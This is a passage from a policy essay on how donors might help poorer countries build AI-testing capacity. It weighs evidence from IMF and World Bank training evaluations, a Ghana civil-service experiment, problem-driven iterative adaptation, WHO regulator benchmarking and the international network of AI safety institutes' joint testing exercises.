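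The bigger gap is that the Fund doesn't systematically assess the longer-term impact of its help, and it hasn't tried to measure whether particular organisations in recipient countries have become more capable. In the case studies, results that lasted generally contributed to the wider change the Fund wanted, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often results last. Health aid has a similar gap. *Effective Technical Assistance in Strengthening Capacity for Health Systems* (Kawooya, 2025) found that projects and their evaluations are often too short to reveal whether gains persist.

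The IMF was also better placed to do this work than AI safety institutes are. It had decades of practice before the evaluation began, while the institutes are only a few years old. The evaluators advised the Fund to watch quality in newer subjects where its staff lacked expertise, and in AI evaluation nearly every subject is new. Even at the Fund, specialists who did this work had limited career prospects and felt that colleagues valued it less than lending or monitoring. A British tester who spent two years in Nairobi would miss two years of work on the newest models, a large sacrifice in a field that changes so fast.

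Poorer and less stable countries would need the most help but might be least able to use it. In the three fragile states that the evaluators studied, most of the Fund's work had limited results in the short term, although it had some major achievements given the circumstances. In one of these states, the amount of help was out of proportion to what the country could absorb. Institutes also cannot solve their staffing problem by doing everything over video. When the pandemic forced the Fund to work remotely, its staff and the officials they advised found remote work useful but not a full substitute for being there.

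### Half of the trainees used what they learned

The World Bank's *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008) looks more closely at what happens after people go back to work. It covers only training, on which the Bank was spending about $720 million a year. More than 90% of this went through ordinary projects, such as a school-building loan that also pays to train teachers. The rest went through the World Bank Institute, the Bank's training arm, which ran about 700 courses a year for some 80,000 people.

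The evaluators surveyed 548 former trainees in Azerbaijan, Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Mexico, Nigeria and Tunisia. They also visited four of these countries to examine 37 training programmes, of which 29 were parts of projects and eight were run by the Institute. There they read the documents and interviewed trainees, their supervisors, policy makers and Bank staff.

Most of the trainees surveyed had learned something. About 45 per cent said that training had made no significant difference to their main duties, but only 8 per cent of this group said this was because they had learned nothing new. They probably learned only a modest amount. In an earlier study of 45 Institute courses, average test scores rose from 42.6 per cent before the course to 53 per cent after it, and about a fifth of the courses produced no statistically significant gain.

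Participants had less success using what they had learned. Among people who trained through projects, 60 per cent reported substantial improvements in key parts of their work, compared with 50 per cent of those who took Institute courses. Many others reported small changes, or changes to secondary duties, but fewer than one in six of them could give an example when interviewers asked. The visits produced similar results. Evaluators could rate 22 project programmes on changes at work, and rated 14 of them good. They could rate 18 on wider capacity, and rated ten good, three middling and five poor. They could rate only three of the Institute's programmes on either measure, and rated only one good.

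More than 90 per cent of trainees found their course interesting and the lecturers good, so poor lecturing wasn't the problem. Half, though, thought the course too short for its subject and too light on practical exercises. The most important feature of a successful design was targeting, which meant working out what the organisation couldn't do, what its staff needed to learn, and who should attend. Over a third of those who reported little effect said the training had little to do with their main duties.

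Follow-up also mattered, but trainees often didn't get it. Half of the 29 project programmes gave adequate support after the course, but only two of the Institute's eight did. A third of the trainees lacked the equipment or money to apply what they had learned. Trainees also had little incentive to apply it where pay was low and promotion didn't depend on merit.

Two cases show how much the value of training depends on the conditions around it. In Burkina Faso, a project taught government personnel managers to assess their staff's performance long before the government decided to introduce such assessments. Even if the managers learned the technique well, they could not yet use it. In Bangladesh, the Institute helped the central bank set up a policy analysis unit that produced high-quality work. This involved far more than a course. The bank's governor strongly supported the unit, and a related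 World Bank project paid for advisers, equipment and salaries. The Bangladeshi case is the better model for an AI testing unit, which would be much like a small team of analysts inside a public body.

The evaluators also found no sign that one kind of trainer consistently did better than another. Of the 15 programmes with satisfactory results, governments ran seven, non-profit groups four, international consultants three and an international organisation one. So although foreign experts may have to supply the first version of an AI evaluation course, since few others can, local trainers might teach it just as well.

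The Bank's management accepted most of the advice but objected to the evidence. Only 23 per cent of the people the evaluators tried to survey had responded, and in Mexico only 11 per cent. If people with something good to report were more likely to answer, the true rate of success would be below half. Management also argued that some courses only aim to inform officials about policy options, and shouldn't have to change anyone's daily work. Both objections are reasonable, and "half" is only a rough figure. But the Institute's own surveys, taken eight to 24 months after its courses, had produced a similar result, with 55 per cent of participants rating their use of what they had learned at five or more out of seven.

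### An experiment in Ghana

Former trainees can't know how they would have worked without the course. To find out, researchers need to compare them with similar people who didn't take it, which they could do in Ghana's civil service.

Ghanaian officials below the rank of director must take a two-week course every few years to qualify for promotion, so almost all of them attend. Senior officials had complained that its sessions on productivity and teamwork were too abstract. In *Training for Productivity*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2017) planned to replace these sessions with three two-hour ones for randomly selected trainees. An international consultant designed the new module with the researchers, and the civil service's regular trainers taught it. Trainees drew diagrams of a problem's causes, wrote a plan to fix something in their own division, and acted out how colleagues might respond.

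The head of the civil service suggested a second version, thinking it might work better to train colleagues together. Imran Rasul told Singh (2026), in *Imran Rasul On The Economics Of Poverty Alleviation*, that the head thought earlier courses had changed little because trainees returned with ideas that colleagues who hadn't attended didn't want to hear. The researchers therefore picked about 40 per cent of the course participants at random and invited their whole divisions to a day of training with the same content.

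The intervention sample had 1,008 officials, according to Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2019), in *Experimental Evidence from Ghana's Civil Service*.

| Individual course in 2017 | No team training | Team training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Comparison group, outside the 1,008 | 561 |
| Two weeks with the old productivity session | 189 | 112 |
| Two weeks with the new module | 83 | 63 |

The researchers tested trainees before and after the training, and surveyed about 3,000 civil servants at the start and again at the end. To see whether work had changed, they audited randomly chosen office files, tracked which tasks each division completed, and checked how quickly and how well divisions answered an internal letter.

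Trainees' scores on the core curriculum rose by 0.7 standard deviations, enough to lift an average trainee above about three-quarters of the group's original scores. Those who took the new module gained a further 0.4 standard deviations on the expanded curriculum. These are respectable effects for a short course, but the scores measure only learning.

*Can training improve organisational culture?*, a 2020 version of the paper by Azulai, Rasul and colleagues, also found better organisational culture and performance six to 18 months after the training. The World Bank's *Evidence Based Training for Civil Servants* adds that participants became more productive, followed better procedures when handling files, and were more likely to see their teams' tasks through. However, the 2019 results showed no improvement in the quality of management anywhere.

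Surprisingly, all of the gains came from training individuals. In the 2020 version, training whole divisions had no effect on culture or performance. *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies* (Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) softens this, calling the team training "less effective". The change of wording may not mean much, since Rasul said the following year that divisions trained as teams had improved little and some had got slightly worse.

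Fornasari and colleagues attribute the difference to the ideas people were willing to propose. Officials who trained alone tended to propose small fixes they could make themselves. Rasul gives the example of booking a meeting room, which took several layers of approval in one ministry, while in the ministry next door people wrote their names on a sheet of paper on the door. When a whole division trained together, junior staff were reluctant to suggest even small fixes in front of their colleagues. They fell back on complaints everyone already shared, such as too little money from the finance ministry, and their plans called for changes across the civil service that no division could make. This happened even when the division's head was absent.

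This explanation is convincing, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and in 2019 they suggested a different one, that people in a group leave reform to each other, which a lone trainee can't do. Career incentives may also have played a part, because officials who took the new module had to discuss their plans, and what they had done about them, in their promotion interviews. The World Bank's evaluation suggests this would help a good deal. But incentives can't easily explain everything, because there was some evidence that adding team training weakened the effect of the individual module on people who had both.

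The Ghana experiment was about raising ideas and solving problems in a hierarchical office, so it doesn't show that a group of engineers can't learn to run a benchmark together. But testers do have to tell their superiors unwelcome things, such as that the chatbot the minister has just announced gives dangerous advice, and the experiment is very relevant to that. Rogger, one of the researchers, reports in *Evidence to Build Leaders and Coalitions for Reform* (2025) that a single trained innovator improved the working environment of the whole division, so a donor with a small budget may not need to train everybody.

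### A two-week course for twenty officials

Suppose a donor offers a two-week course in AI evaluation to twenty officials from one country. Specialists from an established safety institute teach it, and the participants practise with a well-known English-language benchmark on the donor's cloud account.

The closest match in format is a British course that trains civil servants to teach policy evaluation, with five days of teaching spread over two weeks. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) reports a randomised trial of the course with 118 civil servants. Those who got a place ended up about one point more confident on a five-point scale, and with eight more professional contacts, than those who had to wait. They also did slightly better on a knowledge test, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The participants already knew the subject fairly well, and officials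 new to AI testing would have more to gain. Even so, the trial suggests that confidence can rise much more than knowledge. A feedback form on the last day mostly measures confidence, so a course for these officials would probably look very successful at that point even if they had learned little.

The first losses would have come from how participants were chosen, before anyone arrived. The donor writes to several ministries, and some of them send whoever is free or due a trip. A few of the twenty participants will never test or buy an AI system. They may learn as much as anyone else, but what they learn will make no difference to how the country handles AI.

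More would be lost in the first month back at work. The donor's cloud account closes, and no ministry has a budget for a new one. The benchmark was in English, and nobody taught the participants to adapt it to the local language that the health ministry's chatbot uses. Their managers haven't changed their duties, so they have to fit testing in after their existing work. If the World Bank's rate for its Institute's courses held, about ten of the twenty would later report a substantial change in their work. That rate already accounts for participants who were unsuited to the course, but it may be too high because it comes from a voluntary survey.

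Some of the ten would then leave for better pay, and a certificate from a famous institute would make them easier to hire. Rasul described to Singh an experiment in Uganda in which young workers with certified training moved to new employers more readily than apprentices without certificates, often for higher wages. Such moves benefit the workers, but a ministry that had lent out staff for two weeks might object to losing them. If three of the ten left within two years, the remaining seven would be spread over perhaps five ministries.

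Seven people who can test AI systems are a real gain for a country that had none. But if each ministry had only one or two of them, they would have nobody to check their work or cover for them when they were ill. The benchmark they learned would go out of date, and the course would have given them no power to make a vendor or a minister act on their findings. The government might still put them on an organisation chart as its AI safety unit, which critics of aid would call isomorphic mimicry, or copying the outward form of a successful institution without its function.

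Most of these losses are fairly cheap to reduce. The donor could choose a purchase that a ministry must decide on within six months, and invite only people who will work on that decision. The course could use the product itself, in the language its users speak. Participants could leave with a test plan, a year of paid computing time and the name of someone at the institute who will review their first results. A teacher could return after three months. The ministry could agree in writing to give participants time for testing and to discuss their test plans when they come up for promotion. The IMF doesn't ask recipients to promise specific support like this, and its evaluators listed this among the weaknesses of its work.

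All of this would cost more per person. A donor with a fixed budget could pay for it by training ten officials instead of twenty, although it would then have fewer trainees to list in its annual report.

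## The case for starting from local problems

Even a well-designed course can do little for a ministry that gains as much from appearing to test AI as from testing it. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, development researchers at Harvard and the World Bank, think many public organisations in poorer countries are in roughly this position, and that donors help keep them there. They would start with a problem local officials already want to solve, and let the institution develop from the solution.

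### How appearances replace performance

In *Capability Traps?*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) tried to explain how governments can spend decades on reform without getting much better at carrying out their own policies. They looked for the techniques that let failure continue and left aside its deeper causes, which differ from country to country.

The argument starts with donors, who must justify their spending within a few years and can point to a new law more easily than to a better service. *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2012) gives the example of laws requiring competitive bidding for government purchases, which were among the first things that international organisations demanded of Liberia, Afghanistan and Sudan after their wars. Donors could check that the law existed, and then assumed that officials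 and suppliers would obey it. Governments also have reasons to like such reforms, which bring in money and approval without changing many habits. Uganda once scored 99 out of 100 for the quality of its anti-corruption laws. In their 2017 book, *Building State Capability*, the same researchers describe arriving there for a workshop to find newspapers reporting that Britain was suspending a large project because of corruption.

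An organisation can survive on appearance alone if outsiders pay for the right appearance. Development researchers call this isomorphic mimicry, a term they adapted from sociology, and stress that looking like a working organisation earns legitimacy. They compare such an organisation to the harmless scarlet kingsnake, whose coloured bands match those of a deadly coral snake. A government would be practising isomorphic mimicry if it put a few scattered trainees on a chart as its AI safety unit. A company that only looked successful would probably lose its customers, but people who need the police or the courts can't go elsewhere, because a country has one police force and one court system.

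The clearest case in *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) is Solomon Islands, where a large foreign mission set out to restore security and justice after violence in the early 2000s. Its showpieces, a modern courthouse and jail, cost millions of dollars. The paper reports that the courts used the new building twice in its first year and the jail held a handful of inmates. Meanwhile, a backlog of 800 cases kept growing, magistrates seldom visited, and officials were paid only when there was money.

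Governments can fail badly at carrying out even a simple rule. Nearly every country has signed a postal convention that requires it to return undeliverable foreign letters within 30 days. In a study the book describes, researchers posted ten misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries. Within 90 days, Finland, Norway and Uruguay had returned all ten, while 25 countries, including Egypt and Ghana, had returned none.

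Governments and donors then expect the copied organisation to do the same work as the original. Premature load bearing means giving an organisation tasks it can't yet handle, so that it fails at them and loses some of the capability it had. The researchers distinguish how well an organisation performs in good conditions from how much pressure it can take before it stops functioning. For example, an army can march well on parade but collapse in its first battle. In an office, the pressure comes from the gap between what the rules require of officials and what would benefit them more.

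In Kenya and Pakistan, the share of a product's value that customs offices collected rose with the official tariff, but only up to a tariff of about 60 per cent. Above that, the share stopped rising, presumably because importers had so much to gain from paying officers to look away. An AI regulator would be more like the electricity regulators that Indian states set up with legislation copied exactly from abroad. Contrary to reformers' hopes, those regulators did not resist political pressure or set prices high enough to cover costs.

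When the copied institution fails, the obvious remedies do not change the incentives. The government may adopt a better policy, which the same organisation then fails to carry out. Donors may train the staff, which always seems sensible because staff have more to learn. They may also spend more, or run their project through a separate office that works well but costs too much to extend. India tried several of these remedies in its schools from 2001, with bigger budgets, new buildings and more teacher training. In 1996, surveyors in several states had found 48 per cent of rural teachers absent. When they returned in 2008, enrolment was up and many buildings were better, but their preliminary figure for absent teachers was again 48 per cent.

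The researchers say a country is in a capability trap when it keeps adopting reforms and receiving money for them while its ability to carry out policy stagnates or declines.

Each step of this argument is plausible, but the researchers chose cases they knew well, and one of those cases, Mozambique, fits the theory less neatly than they suggest. Mozambique introduced model budget laws and a modern financial information system, and a standard assessment ranked its budget system above every other in Africa except those of South Africa and Mauritius. Its scores averaged a B for what was on paper and a C for what officials actually did, and officials complained that nobody had asked them what they needed. Yet money moved through the new system more efficiently than ever before, and a C is not a failure. Mozambique may have copied the laws and systems first and been partway to making them work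 in practice.

### How long weak states would take to catch up

The researchers also calculated that, at their past pace, the weakest states would need centuries to match the strongest. They rescaled outside organizations' ratings of how well governments work so that Somalia, at the bottom, scored 1 and Singapore scored 10. Few ratings go back very far, so they estimated each country's average pace from its present score and the number of years since independence, assuming that every country had started at Somalia's level.

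Myanmar, for example, scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence.

- Pace: (2.5 − 1) ÷ 60 = 0.025 points a year
- Distance to Singapore: 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 points
- Time: 7.5 ÷ 0.025 = 300 years

For the 15 weakest countries, the average across three ratings was 672 years.

The arithmetic is right, but small changes in the inputs change the answer a lot. If Myanmar's score were 3, the answer would be 210 years, and if it were 2, the answer would be 480. A different rating in the same exercise gave 750. The date of independence matters even more. Haiti and the Republic of Congo had almost the same score, 3.2 and 3.1, but the estimate was 640 years for Haiti and only 158 for Congo, because Haiti became independent in 1804 and Congo in 1960. The calculation also assumes that countries started at Somalia's level. Many surely started higher and so have progressed even more slowly than the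 calculation implies, which would strengthen the researchers' case.

The most questionable assumption is that a country will keep changing at its past average rate. Pritchett and colleagues called their calculations "illustrative arithmetic" rather than predictions, and noted that a country's past economic growth is a poor guide to its future growth. On one rating of government effectiveness, Haiti declined between 1998 and 2008, so at that pace it would never rise from its score of −1.29 to the developing-country median of −0.467, which is roughly the level of Tanzania or Guatemala. They also tried other rates. If Haiti improved at the average pace of the 20 fastest improvers, 0.058 points a year, it would close the gap of 0.823 points in about 14 years.

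Even the recent record depends on who is measuring. By another rating, Haiti had been improving since 1984 fast enough to reach the median in 68 years, and Liberia, which was recovering from civil war, was on course to reach it in 13.

The 2017 book repeated the exercise for 102 developing countries, using changes measured since 1996. It set a lower target of 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, just above Uruguay's score. Only eight countries had reached it, and 70 of the 102 were getting worse. The fast pace here is that of a country at the 90th percentile of improvement.

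| Country and target | At its average pace since independence | At its own recent pace | At a fast improver's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, to the median developing country | More than 50 years | Never | 14 years |
| Guatemala, to strong capability | 572 years | Never | 96 years |

Some of the apparent decline may come from the method. One of the two ratings behind these trends sets the average country at zero every year, so whenever some countries rise, others have to fall. The researchers reply that the other rating, which doesn't do this, fell faster on average.

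The more modest claim that the quality of governance very rarely improves quickly still holds. Wood (2011), in *Isomorphic mimicry*, a review of the first paper, thought the paper imperfect but valuable for showing this. Even at the pace of the fastest improvers, Haiti would need 24 years to reach the level of Mexico or Thailand, while a donor's plan typically runs for three to five years.

These figures describe whole states, but an AI testing unit might have ten people, and capability varies widely within a country. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014 and runs the world's largest elections, while studies in two of its states found 40 to 70 per cent of health workers absent. A good testing unit is therefore quite possible in a weak state, and building one needn't take centuries.

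### Problem-driven iterative adaptation

Andrews and colleagues propose an alternative called problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA), in which local teams choose a problem and work on it in short cycles of trial and correction. They describe PDIA as more a synthesis of other people's ideas than a new theory.

1. Officials name a problem that they and their superiors care about, such as a ministry's unpaid bills. "We have no AI safety institute" would be a poor choice, because it is a missing solution and settles the answer in advance.
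2. They break the problem down into its causes, and pick one that they have some power to change.
3. Someone senior gives them permission to depart from normal procedure. Without this, an experiment that goes wrong could damage a career.
4. They try something small within weeks, look at what happened, and then adjust it or drop it. A conventional evaluation would deliver its lessons after the project had ended.
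5. They involve the people who will have to carry out the change, or who could block it. Once something works, they spread it and make it routine, with a new rule or office if it needs one.

Outsiders can coach the team, pay for some of the work and describe what other countries have done, but they don't choose the problem or prescribe the answer. Laws and organisation charts still matter but come near the end, because the researchers believe that institutions are more often the result of success than its cause.

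### Two ways to found a testing body

Suppose a government has a two-year grant for AI testing. Its health ministry already uses a chatbot that misses some pregnancy emergencies when women write in the main local language.

On one path, the government starts by creating an institution. Consultants adapt the charter of a foreign AI safety institute, and the cabinet approves it in the fourth month. The organisation chart has divisions for model evaluation, standards, research and international cooperation, but 19 of the 25 posts are empty. By the eighth month the institute has a website and has joined two networks, and the donor's progress report is very positive.

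The cabinet then asks the institute, which has two engineers, to review every AI system that ministries use, comment on a draft law and assess the newest foreign models. The engineers run a public English-language benchmark on the model behind the health chatbot, and the institute publishes the model's good score. The charter lets the institute request the chatbot's logs but sets no penalty for refusing, and the vendor refuses. Midwives know about the emergencies the chatbot missed but have never heard of the institute. When a newspaper reports a death, the minister concludes that the institute lacks capacity, and the donor pays for a new strategy and a study tour.

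On the other path, the government starts with the chatbot. A deputy minister, tired of complaints from clinics, asks two engineers, a midwife, a translator and a procurement officer to find out what is going wrong. She gives them two days a week and promises to read the results. In the first two weeks they gather 80 questions that patients have asked, and midwives write down what a safe answer to each would contain. Forty of the questions describe emergencies, and the chatbot misses 15 of these.

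The team suspects the translation and persuades the vendor to add a list of local phrases, but this fixes little beyond the phrases on the list. In the next cycle they try a cruder rule, which sends a nurse any message that mentions pregnancy along with pain, bleeding or water. The rule works until the fifth month, when the vendor updates the model and some of the old failures return. The procurement officer, who had seemed the least useful member of the team, then has the renewed contract require a test before every update and give the team access to the logs. By the eighteenth month the agriculture ministry wants help with its own chatbot, and the team needs a manager, a budget line and stronger legal powers. Somebody drafts a charter that mostly describes the work the team already does.

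The second path looks much better for patients, but it has drawbacks. For a year and a half, the country has no institute to represent it at international meetings. The team depends heavily on one deputy minister, who may move to another post, and it might have picked a problem because it was easy to fix. A more serious drawback is that PDIA relies on failures that people notice. No ministry has a failing system that would lead it to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a country that waited for a local problem of this kind would not run the test until after a disaster.

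Eswatini's safety centre falls between the two paths because it began with an ambitious title but is starting work on a system of its own.

### What evaluations have found

Much of the experience with PDIA comes from African budget offices. In April 2017, Harvard's Building State Capability programme began working with the Collaborative Africa Budget Reform Initiative (CABRI), an intergovernmental organisation in South Africa (Building State Capability, *CABRI*). Teams of officials spend eight months on a locally identified public finance problem (CABRI, *Building capabilities for functional PFM in Africa*, 2019). The problems listed for 2017 include poor selection of investment projects and spending commitments larger than the government's income (CABRI, *Building PFM Capabilities*).

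A team from The Gambia tried to reduce the government's overdue bills. According to CABRI's *Getting things done*, the team trained accountants and procurement officers in budget reporting and the risks of arrears. It then planned new spending guidelines, a legal definition of arrears, and prepaid electricity for ministries that were paying after use. These steps are modest and sensible, and a foreign adviser working from a model budget law might never have thought of prepaid electricity. Their success depends on whether the unpaid bills fell and stayed down.

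CABRI's *Building Public Finance Capabilities in Africa 2023-2024* (2024) reports that teams from Benin, Guinea, Lesotho and Nigeria took part in a later round. Lesotho and Nigeria had also sent teams in 2017. Their return suggests that governments find the programme worthwhile, but it is weak evidence that the programme works, because governments also keep sending people on training courses that change very little.

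*Is the problem driven iterative adaptation approach (PDIA) a panacea* (2023) used interviews, direct observation and a short survey to examine the method's use for budget reform in six African countries. It found that PDIA delivered results in the short term. This is encouraging, but aid projects already produce short-term results fairly often, and interviews and observation can't establish what the same officials would have achieved without the method. The study described empirical assessment of PDIA as "in its infancy", 11 years after the paper that proposed the method.

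A later Harvard paper, *Development as Capability Building* (2026), distinguishes ordinary capability, the ability to carry out established tasks reliably, from adaptive capability, the ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems and find new ways to work. The distinction suits AI testing well, since running a known benchmark takes ordinary capability, while noticing that the benchmark is no longer informative takes adaptive capability. The paper suggests that people develop adaptive capability better by working on problems than through training or technical assistance alone. But its evidence has a similar weakness to the earlier evidence, because it includes the reflections of PDIA participants, who tend to speak well of programmes they have spent months on.

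PDIA is one type of adaptive programme, in which staff change their plans as they learn. Christian Aid Ireland's *The difference learning makes* (2022) followed the charity's own adaptive programmes for three years and found multiple cases where the approach contributed to better development outcomes. The evaluators had accompanied the programmes since 2019, so they would have understood the work far better than evaluators who visited only briefly, but they may also have found it harder to be critical.

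Reviews of adaptive management are cautious. A rapid desk review by K4D, a British-funded research service, found a substantial literature on how to run adaptive programmes but less evidence about them. In *Tom Aston continues yesterday’s summary of what we know about adaptive management*, Aston called for a synthesis of what is known about their effectiveness in different settings. The first part of that summary, on Oxfam's blog, quotes an aid toolkit that includes a positive association between monitoring and good results in its case for adaptation. This is weak support, because well-run projects probably monitor more and succeed more anyway.

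The closest thing to a controlled test of PDIA may be the experiment in Ghana's civil service, although it was not designed as one. The exercises in its new training module resembled a PDIA team's first steps. The gains from training individuals support PDIA's emphasis on small problems that people can fix themselves, but the poor results from training whole divisions raise doubts about a method that relies on teams. PDIA teams get months of coaching and permission from their superiors, which might make junior members more willing to speak up, but this is a guess that needs testing.

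### Speed, scale and the uses of copying

The thin evidence is embarrassing for researchers who criticise donors for rewarding appearances. They call their book the second word on the subject, neither the first nor the last. They also argue that rigorously evaluating a single project does little to explain how an organisation would come to adopt a good idea widely. That may be true, but it's a poor reason to go without comparisons. A programme could ask each ministry to propose two problems, then randomly choose which one gets a team.

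Local solutions are harder to scale. Pritchett and colleagues themselves complain that small local projects rarely change the system around them, and that promising reforms in India often disappear when the official who led them moves on. PDIA teams could easily run into the same problems. The researchers propose involving many people from the start and letting practices spread through networks of officials instead of by order from the top. They also see promise in "cash on delivery" aid, in which donors pay for measured progress and let the country choose the method. This would at least reward a government for extending what works, but it wouldn't help much with a problem that nobody can yet measure.

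Supporters of starting from local problems would also reply that the seemingly faster alternative is often no faster. With American support, Afghanistan began a national land survey in 1966. By 1977 it had covered about 45 per cent of landowners and had not issued a single title deed. A later national strategy aimed to start registering titles in every urban and rural area by the end of 2008. Working in short cycles helps when an AI vendor changes its product every few months. But a team that tests one chatbot at a time will fall behind if ministries are buying dozens, and some of the untested ones will do harm in the meantime.

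The last objection is that copying sometimes comes before real function. The researchers accept this for some tasks. Washing hands prevents infection even if people don't know why, and every country should copy an effective vaccine. They don't accept it for organisations whose work is complex and contentious. "Fake it until you make it", they write, may help an individual for a while, but it won't build an organisation's capability in the long run. There is also no single form to copy. Dutch schools do well under a system that pays for pupils to attend a school of their choice, which looks quite different from the large education ministries elsewhere. Even where successful forms converge, people still have to practise them. Top tennis players hit the ball in nearly the same way, but nobody can acquire Roger Federer's forehand just by copying it.

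The case for starting from local problems shows that copying other countries isn't enough, but it is weaker as an argument that copying can't help. Copying clearly can help with AI testing. Standard benchmark software and logging procedures work much the same in Nairobi as in London, and a new team would waste months inventing its own. Legal powers also have to be written down before anyone can use them. A government might therefore borrow another country's clause on access to vendors' logs in the first month, try it on one contract, and see whether its testers can cope before asking them to inspect everything else.

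## The case for shared testing and reliance on other regulators

A new testing unit could save far more time by using another country's test results than by borrowing its software and legal clauses. Companies sell the same few AI models almost everywhere. If Singapore has already tested whether a model will help someone commit fraud, a ministry in Zambia has little reason to repeat the whole test. Supporters of shared testing think most countries need only a small team that can read such results critically, add tests for local languages and uses, and act on what it finds.

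*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS shortly before the network's members first met, argued that institutes could save time, staff and money by dividing the work. Common definitions would also let each government set its own limits on a shared scale, so a company would not have to prove a product safe by ten different measures in ten countries. But CSIS warned that cooperation takes scarce staff time.

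Medicines regulators have relied on each other's work for much longer than AI testers have, so their experience is a good guide to what reliance requires.

### From application to approval

Reliance means that a regulator uses another regulator's assessment to help make its own decision. For example, a company that wants to sell a medicine in Ghana sends the Ghanaian regulator a dossier in a standard international format. The dossier describes how the company makes the medicine and gives the results of laboratory studies, animal studies and clinical trials. The company usually also has to show that another country has approved the medicine. The regulator's staff check that the dossier is complete, then decide how much of the science to review themselves.

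If the World Health Organization (WHO) has already vetted the medicine through its prequalification programme, Ghana's regulator may check only that it is the same product. If another regulator it trusts has approved the medicine, it may do an abridged review, which uses that regulator's assessment and focuses on matters that could differ locally, such as whether the medicine remains stable in a hot storeroom. Otherwise it reviews all the evidence. In all cases, Ghana's regulator can question the company and makes the final decision.

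Relying properly on another regulator's work requires a lot of documentation. Egypt has a procedure for biological products, such as vaccines, that American or European regulators have already approved. In the fuller version of this procedure, the company must submit the foreign regulator's complete, unredacted assessment report, the questions that regulator asked, the answers it received, and a letter confirming that the product is the same one.

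Reliance appeals to regulators because they are short-staffed. Tanzania's regulator has fewer than two staff per million inhabitants, compared with about 30 in Egypt. In South Africa, a new application waits about a year before anyone starts to assess it.

### How WHO scores regulators

A regulator that relies on others has to know which ones it can trust. WHO began scoring vaccine regulators in 1997, and in 2013 it started to merge its scoring systems into one, the Global Benchmarking Tool. Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues (2020) describe how it works in *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool*. Most of them were WHO staff, so their paper is more reliable on the tool's method than on its success.

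Assessors look at the regulatory system as a whole and at eight functions: approving products, monitoring side effects, policing the market, licensing businesses, inspecting them, testing samples, overseeing clinical trials and releasing batches of vaccine. They rate 268 items on a four-step scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". The ratings determine a maturity level for each function. At level 1, a country has some elements of a regulatory system. At level 2, it partly performs the essential functions. At level 3, the minimum target for most countries, its system is stable, well-functioning and integrated. At level 4, the system performs at an advanced level and continuously improves.

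A regulator's overall level is that of its lowest-rated function, so a regulator with one function at level 2 and all the others at level 3 is at level 2. This is strict, but a good laboratory can't protect patients if nobody inspects the factories.

The regulator scores itself first. An international team led by WHO then checks the scores, sometimes by watching an inspection, and the results feed into a plan for fixing the gaps. In 2020, WHO put only 50 of its 194 member states at level 3 or 4 and 99 at level 1, although some of these levels were estimates based on older assessments.

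Tanzania was the first African country to reach level 3, in December 2018. WHO had evaluated its regulators earlier that year and required changes, which they made within months, but they had already been improving for some years. Ghana came next. Nigeria and, for vaccines only, Egypt followed in March 2022, according to CGTN's *Egypt, Nigeria medicines regulators achieve WHO maturity level 3 statuses* (2022). South Africa joined later in 2022, also for vaccines only, and Zimbabwe had joined by mid-2024. Senegal and Rwanda came next, then Ethiopia by October 2025. Mozambique became the tenth in August 2026, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026).

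That leaves 44 African countries below level 3. About two a year have reached it since mid-2024, and at that pace the rest would need more than twenty years. Some have been trying for a long time. Namibia set up its medicines council under a 2003 law, and in October 2025 WHO was still helping it work towards level 3. This slow pace is a strong argument for reliance, because patients need safe medicines now.

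WHO also reassesses regulators it has already rated, a kind of follow-up that few aid projects receive. In August 2026 it confirmed that South Africa had kept its level for vaccines, according to the country's regulator, SAHPRA (2026).

### Joint reviews and the African Medicines Agency

Regulators can also conduct reviews jointly. In East and southern Africa, assessors from several countries examine the same dossier together, and each country then makes its own decision. The African Medicines Agency, a treaty body based in Kigali, is meant to coordinate such work across the continent.

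Its head, Delese Mimi Darko, gave the reasons in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026). A vaccine manufacturer had asked her whether the agency could save it from going through a completely separate process in every country. Darko thought repeated procedures cost companies time and money but harmed patients more, because good products reached them late. She did not want to replace national regulators.

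So far the agency has mostly been setting itself up. In October 2026 it held its first "AMA Week" and named committees of scientific and regulatory experts (allAfrica, *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation*, 2026). The same week, the AIDS Healthcare Foundation was still urging governments to ratify the treaty faster (Hir, *AHF urges African nations to strengthen medicines regulation*, 2026).

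To judge whether any of this gets medicines to patients sooner, an evaluator would compare approval times for similar products before and after a country began to rely on other regulators, while allowing for other changes such as new staff. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues count the countries that WHO has scored but give no approval times, and the agency is too new for a before-and-after comparison. Nigeria aims to approve a medicine within 120 working days and South Africa aims for 472 for a new drug, but actual waits may differ from these targets. A rise in maturity level is good evidence that a regulator has become better organised, but much weaker evidence that it has become faster.

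### Three joint tests of AI

The nearest AI equivalent is the three joint testing exercises that the international network of safety institutes ran, all on models that were already public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the ten members did, based on the published reports.

In the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one large open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one of these in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

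The second, in February 2025, had a cybersecurity part and a larger part on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the language results. Members translated English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and native speakers at the institutes then graded them again.

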